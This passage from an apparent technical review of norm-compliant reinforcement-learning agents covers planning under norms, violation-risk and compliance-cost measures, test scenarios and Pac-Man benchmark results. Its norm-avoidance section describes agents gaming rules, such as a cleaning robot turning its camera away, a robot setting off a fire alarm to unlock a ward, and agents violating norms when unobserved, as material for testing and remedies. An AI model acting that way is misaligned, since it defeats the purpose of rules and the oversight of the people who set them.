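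If the simulation reaches the goal without a violation, the agent commits to it. Otherwise, the agent searches for compliant routes that use lower items on the lists and picks the one that departs least from its preferences. If it finds none, it drops the goal. Hübner and colleagues do not let the agent invent new plans, because they treat the developer's plans as a safety boundary.

The test took place on a grid where the shortest path to the destination crossed a limited traffic zone. The developer's plans moved the agent towards its destination and contained no norms. When a norm banned agents from the zone after step 10, the agent drove through the zone, left before the ban began, and finished its trip outside the zone. This route was shorter than avoiding the zone altogether. When the ban applied only before step 10, the agent waited for six steps and then took the direct path.

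This shows that the agent can adapt to a norm it finds at runtime without reprogramming. But the demonstration uses only one small grid and does not compare the agent with a planner. The search for alternatives can also be slow. With nine possible moves in each cell, including waiting, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of ten moves, although a program can save work by recognising when two sequences lead to the same pair of states. As defined, the first simulation ends only at a violation or the goal, so an agent whose preferred moves take it back and forth in front of a wall would simulate forever. Limiting the number of steps would prevent this.

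Dropping the goal can also violate a norm. If the hospital robot must deliver a drug by noon, doing nothing breaks that duty. Hübner and colleagues plan to let a later version decide to violate a norm, an ability the robot would need for the urgent drug order in the closed ward.

Waiting for a ban to end is usually harmless, but an agent that can foresee when norms become active can also evade them. For example, a cleaning robot that must mop up any spill it detects could turn its camera away from the floor. Alcaraz compares such norm avoidance with reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designer wanted. In experiments on norm avoidance, Alcaraz distinguishes between exceptions that the agent brings about itself and those that come from outside. A designer could use this distinction to let the agent wait for a ban to expire but forbid it to switch norms on or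 off by its own actions.

### Predicting or computing a full policy

When a person makes the decisions, as in the convoy example, even a perfect policy helps only if the person follows it, so the assistant has to predict what the person will do. Prediction still takes some planning in advance, because the assistant needs a policy for each goal the user might have, and those policies must resemble what people really do. If the commander always arranges escorts at the last minute and the user model leaves this out, the assistant will keep predicting violations that never happen.

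For an agent that controls its own actions, the choice depends on how uncertain the environment is and how often the norms change. Hübner and colleagues assume that every action has a known result and that nothing else changes the environment. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the ward closes while the hospital robot is inside, in which case the robot is fined 20. If the robot simulates only the most likely future, the ward stays open, so it takes the short route. A policy computed with the probabilities gives the short route a value of $7 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ and the long route a value of 3, so the robot takes the long route. Errors in the model also add up. If each predicted step is right 95 percent of the time, a 20-step forecast is entirely right only about 36 percent of the time.

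A full policy also covers the states that follow a violation, so it already specifies what the robot should do if it skids into the ward. But the planner needs the transition probabilities and all the norms beforehand, and with many changing norms the MDP may be too large to solve. If a message arrives that area 15 has become unsafe, an agent that looks ahead can include the new norm in its next check, while a policy that did not allow for this change has to be recomputed.

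An agent can also combine a policy learned in training with a supervisor that checks its actions while it acts, as Pac-Man did in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. In the larger maze, Pac-Man can get trapped between two ghosts and have to eat one of them. Over 1,000 games in that maze, the agent with both ate 21 ghosts, compared with 43 for the agent with only the supervisor and 34 for the agent with only the training. The difference between 43 and 34 is small enough to be due to chance.

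## Testing a norm-aware agent

Testing a norm-aware agent requires more than one measure, as well as situations chosen to make the agent fail. Counting violations is not enough, because an agent can score zero by never leaving its starting point or by finding a way around the norm.

### Violation risk and the cost of compliance

In their 2012 work on contracts, Fagundes and colleagues showed how to calculate the risk of violating norms under a particular policy, using a simulated aerospace aftermarket as their example. "Risk" can mean the probability $P$ of at least one violation or the expected number $N$ of violations. If $v(s')$ is 1 when state $s'$ violates the norm and 0 otherwise, a policy $\pi$ has

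$$P^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\left[v(s') + (1 - v(s'))\,P^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

$$N^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\left[v(s') + N^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Both resemble the Bellman equation, but they don't take a maximum over actions because the policy is already fixed. They also have no discount factor, because a later violation counts as much as an earlier one.

When the hospital robot always tries the ward, a porter catches it there half the time and carries it back to the pharmacy. Each attempt is one entry, and half of the attempts lead to another, so the expected number of entries per delivery is $N = 1 + 0.5N$, which gives $N = 2$. Half of the entries bring a fine, so the robot averages one fine per delivery. On average, one delivery in 16 involves at least five entries.

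Without the porter, $P$ would still be 1, but $N$ would fall to 1. If the fine does not deter the robot, the porter therefore doubles the number of times it enters the ward. This is a poor result if the ward is closed because of an infection. A hospital that counted only its fines would also miss half of the violations, so a tester should count violating states in the simulation rather than sanctions.

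The cost of compliance is the utility that an agent loses by keeping the norms. Fagundes and colleagues measured it in 2016 and examined how much more complex norms make the agent's reasoning. For the hospital robot, the cost before sanctions is $7 - 3 = 4$ per delivery, which measures the norm's burden on the task. With the porter and a fine of 1, always trying the ward is worth 5, so the cost falls to 2, and at a fine of 3 it is zero. Once sanctions are included, the cost is how much a self-interested agent would gain by breaking the norm.

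In Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 Pac-Man results, banning the DQN agent from eating ghosts lowered its score by 621 points per game. The 3.7 ghosts it had been eating per game were worth about 740 points, but it recovered part of that loss by winning 93 percent of its games under the ban instead of 84 percent. Before sanctions are subtracted, norms cannot raise an exact planner's expected reward, because the planner could also choose the compliant policy without them. A learning agent can earn more with norms if it happened to learn a worse policy without them.

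After $n$ independent runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence, so an agent that makes 1,000 deliveries without a violation could still have a rate of three per thousand. Neufeld and colleagues averaged their main results over 20 separately trained policies and tested each for 10,000 games. They also trained new agents with the penalties they selected, because the best score in a search of 100 settings is partly luck.

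A total also combines violations that happened for different reasons. A tester could sort the violations by the four types of disobedience that Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish, so that an agent is not penalized for a justified exception.

### Five situations to test

| Situation | Test in the hospital | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Two norms of equal rank | Two doctors order urgent drugs for opposite ends of the building | The robot delivers neither, or its choice depends on the order in which the tester entered the norms |
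| An unlucky transition | The tester puts the robot inside the closed ward | The robot stays there, or ignores the closure from then on |
| A violation nobody can detect | Staff switch off the cameras | A robot that should put compliance first enters the ward |
| A norm added after planning | Staff close a second ward at noon | The robot keeps to its old route, or stops working while it computes a new one |
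| Two modules that disagree | Each lobby's module contains only the fine for its own door | The robot moves between the lobbies and never delivers |

Some methods are not designed for the first test. Makarova and Abbas, in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), improve an agent's policy under deontic constraints but do not yet address conflicts between norms. Neufeld and colleagues' scoring formula lets two norms share a rank, and a percentage point of compliance then counts the same for both. If the two drug orders are equally urgent, the agent may choose between them arbitrarily, but it should not stand halfway between the patients.

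Ordinary trial runs may never produce the unlucky transition. If the robot skids into the ward on 1 percent of its trips, 100 trips have a 37 percent chance of including no skid. Placing the robot in the ward directly is therefore better. When accidents are unavoidable, the tester should compare the robot's number of violations with the lowest number any policy could achieve.

The robot's purpose determines whether it should pass the undetectable-violation test. The self-interested agent of Fagundes and colleagues should enter the ward once the cameras are off, but a robot that puts compliance first should behave as it did when they were on. A tester can also leave just one corridor unwatched, as the 2014 model of Fagundes and colleagues allows, and see whether the robot starts to prefer that corridor.

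When a norm is added after training, the tester should record how long the agent takes to adapt and how many violations it commits in the meantime. AIhub notes that the original normative restraining bolts require retraining. The deep-learning version may also need a new search for penalties. Neufeld and colleagues trained five policies for each of 100 settings, and their longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core. If every run took that long, training all 500 policies would take one core about 104 days, although the runs can be split across many cores.

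Adam and Eiter, in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), instead repair an existing policy when a norm violation occurs. Their method needs an abstract model of the environment and handles only obligations that must hold continuously. The tester should also remove a norm to check that the agent stops following it. A robot that still takes the long route after the ward reopens loses 4 per delivery, but this will not appear in a violation count.

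A robot caught between two modules may also commit no violations, because it never uses either door. The tester should therefore record the share of deliveries that the robot completes within a time limit. The tester should also start it from every position, since the robot may get stuck in a loop from only a few of them.

### Norm avoidance

An agent can avoid a norm by staying out of the situations that activate it. In Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO thesis, norm avoidance instead means exploiting an exception to a norm and then doing what the norm forbids. Alcaraz compares this to people adopting dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. An earlier paper, *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025), presents remedies and benchmark examples.

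Suppose robots may enter the closed ward in an emergency. A robot could set off the fire alarm and then take the short route. It would not violate the closure, and it would still collect its 7 points if setting off the alarm did not reduce its reward. An evaluator could not detect this from the violation risk or the cost of compliance.

In the thesis, an exception "defeats" a norm. If an agent then does what the defeated norm forbids, this is norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse:

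- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent has no compliant route to its goal.
- The agent triggered the exception on a compliant route to one of its goals, and every compliant route to that goal would have triggered it.

As printed, the definition requires both excuses at once, but the thesis's examples make sense only if one is enough. In one example, a car may drive on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the road, but should take a detour if there is one. In another, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. If it waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds, it is avoiding the norm, because it could have left on time and kept to the limit.

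The remedy extends the lexicographic agent. The agent is responsible for an exception if it took an action when another available action would have made the exception less likely. In the most complete version, called Lex-O, it compares its options in this order:

1. the fewest violations;
2. the least non-compliance with norms that the agent is responsible for defeating, unless the second excuse applies;
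3. the most goals reached;
4. the least non-compliance of any kind;
5. the highest reward.

For the hospital robot, the fire-alarm plan and the long route tie on violations of the closure. The long route ranks higher at step 2 because the robot would be responsible for the emergency under the fire-alarm plan.

Alcaraz tested the remedy on six cases, including the car and the tram. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. A simpler version with steps 1, 2 and 5 succeeded in four, a version with all five steps but without the excuse succeeded in five, and Lex-O succeeded in all six. The cases are deterministic and tiny, and Alcaraz decided which behaviour was correct. The last two versions differ in one case, where an agent becomes entitled to buy more energy from the grid by sharing energy with its neighbours, and Alcaraz accepts that readers may disagree about it.

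The test for responsibility is also very strict. A robot that chooses a corridor where it is slightly more likely to set off a smoke detector becomes responsible for the alarm, and a small error in its learned values could also make it responsible. The taxi that waited until evening so that it could speed would be responsible too, even though it did not cause nightfall. But the remedy does not cover two agents that trigger exceptions for each other.

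Avoiding a situation that triggers a norm is harmless if the people the norm protects are no worse off than if the agent had entered the situation and complied. A robot that uses another lobby so that it never has to give way to stretchers still leaves their path clear. But if a robot must help any patient it sees fall, and uses only empty corridors to avoid this duty, patients lose the help the norm was meant to provide.

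A tester can look for avoidance by running the agent with and without the norm and comparing how often exceptions arise. Neufeld and colleagues report a similar comparison for Pac-Man's permission to eat blue ghosts. The DQN agent ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game under the norms and 1.85 without them, so the norms hardly changed its behaviour. The PPO agent ate only 0.73 and scored 963 points, compared with DQN's 1,214. It had the opposite problem of making too little use of the permission, probably because it had difficulty telling the ghosts apart.

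### How strong the evidence is

Most of the evidence comes from small simulated worlds that each research group built for itself. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched 605 papers for work on ethical learning agents and analysed several dozen. Very few teams shared a test setting, and most compared their agents with baselines that did not account for ethics. Beating such a baseline shows that the norms have an effect, but it doesn't show that one method is better than another.

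*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds that test environments often share the assumptions of the approach they are used to support. In the road network of Fagundes and colleagues, for example, agents cannot see each other, which may cause the coordination problems that the direction norms are meant to solve. Agents that could see each other might need fewer norms.

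Random MDPs avoid this bias, but they only show how computing time and reward change as the number of norms grows. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues' random trials are still valuable because they compare two of the main frameworks, the modular planner and the full normative MDP, on the same problems. There is even less evidence from physical robots. Rustagi and colleagues' indoor warehouse is a rare example.

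Pac-Man is the closest thing to a shared test domain. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues published code for six sets of norms that include a permission, a deadline, a conflict and a contrary-to-duty obligation. For the two simplest sets, they compared restraining bolts with Adam and Eiter's policy fixes and with OFTEN-DeepRL, which builds such fixes into deep learning:

| Method | All ghosts forbidden: violations per game | Score | Blue ghosts permitted: violations per game | Score |
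|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Restraining bolts, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DeepRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

Restraining bolts are clearly better when all ghosts are forbidden. With the permission, which method is better depends on how much a violation matters compared with the score. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the figures for the other two methods come from an earlier paper and the agents with restraining bolts trained on more samples.

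The agent was not compared with other methods on the harder sets of norms, because those methods need specially written models. One of these sets requires Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost. The PPO agent ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to give up the turn only 0.003 times per game. These agents received a prepared list of features, such as the ghosts' positions. When DQN agents had to learn from images instead, they could handle single norms, but training failed on the sets with conflicting norms.

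Pac-Man also cannot show how a self-interested agent would behave if an authority missed some violations, because the agent in the game receives a penalty for every one.
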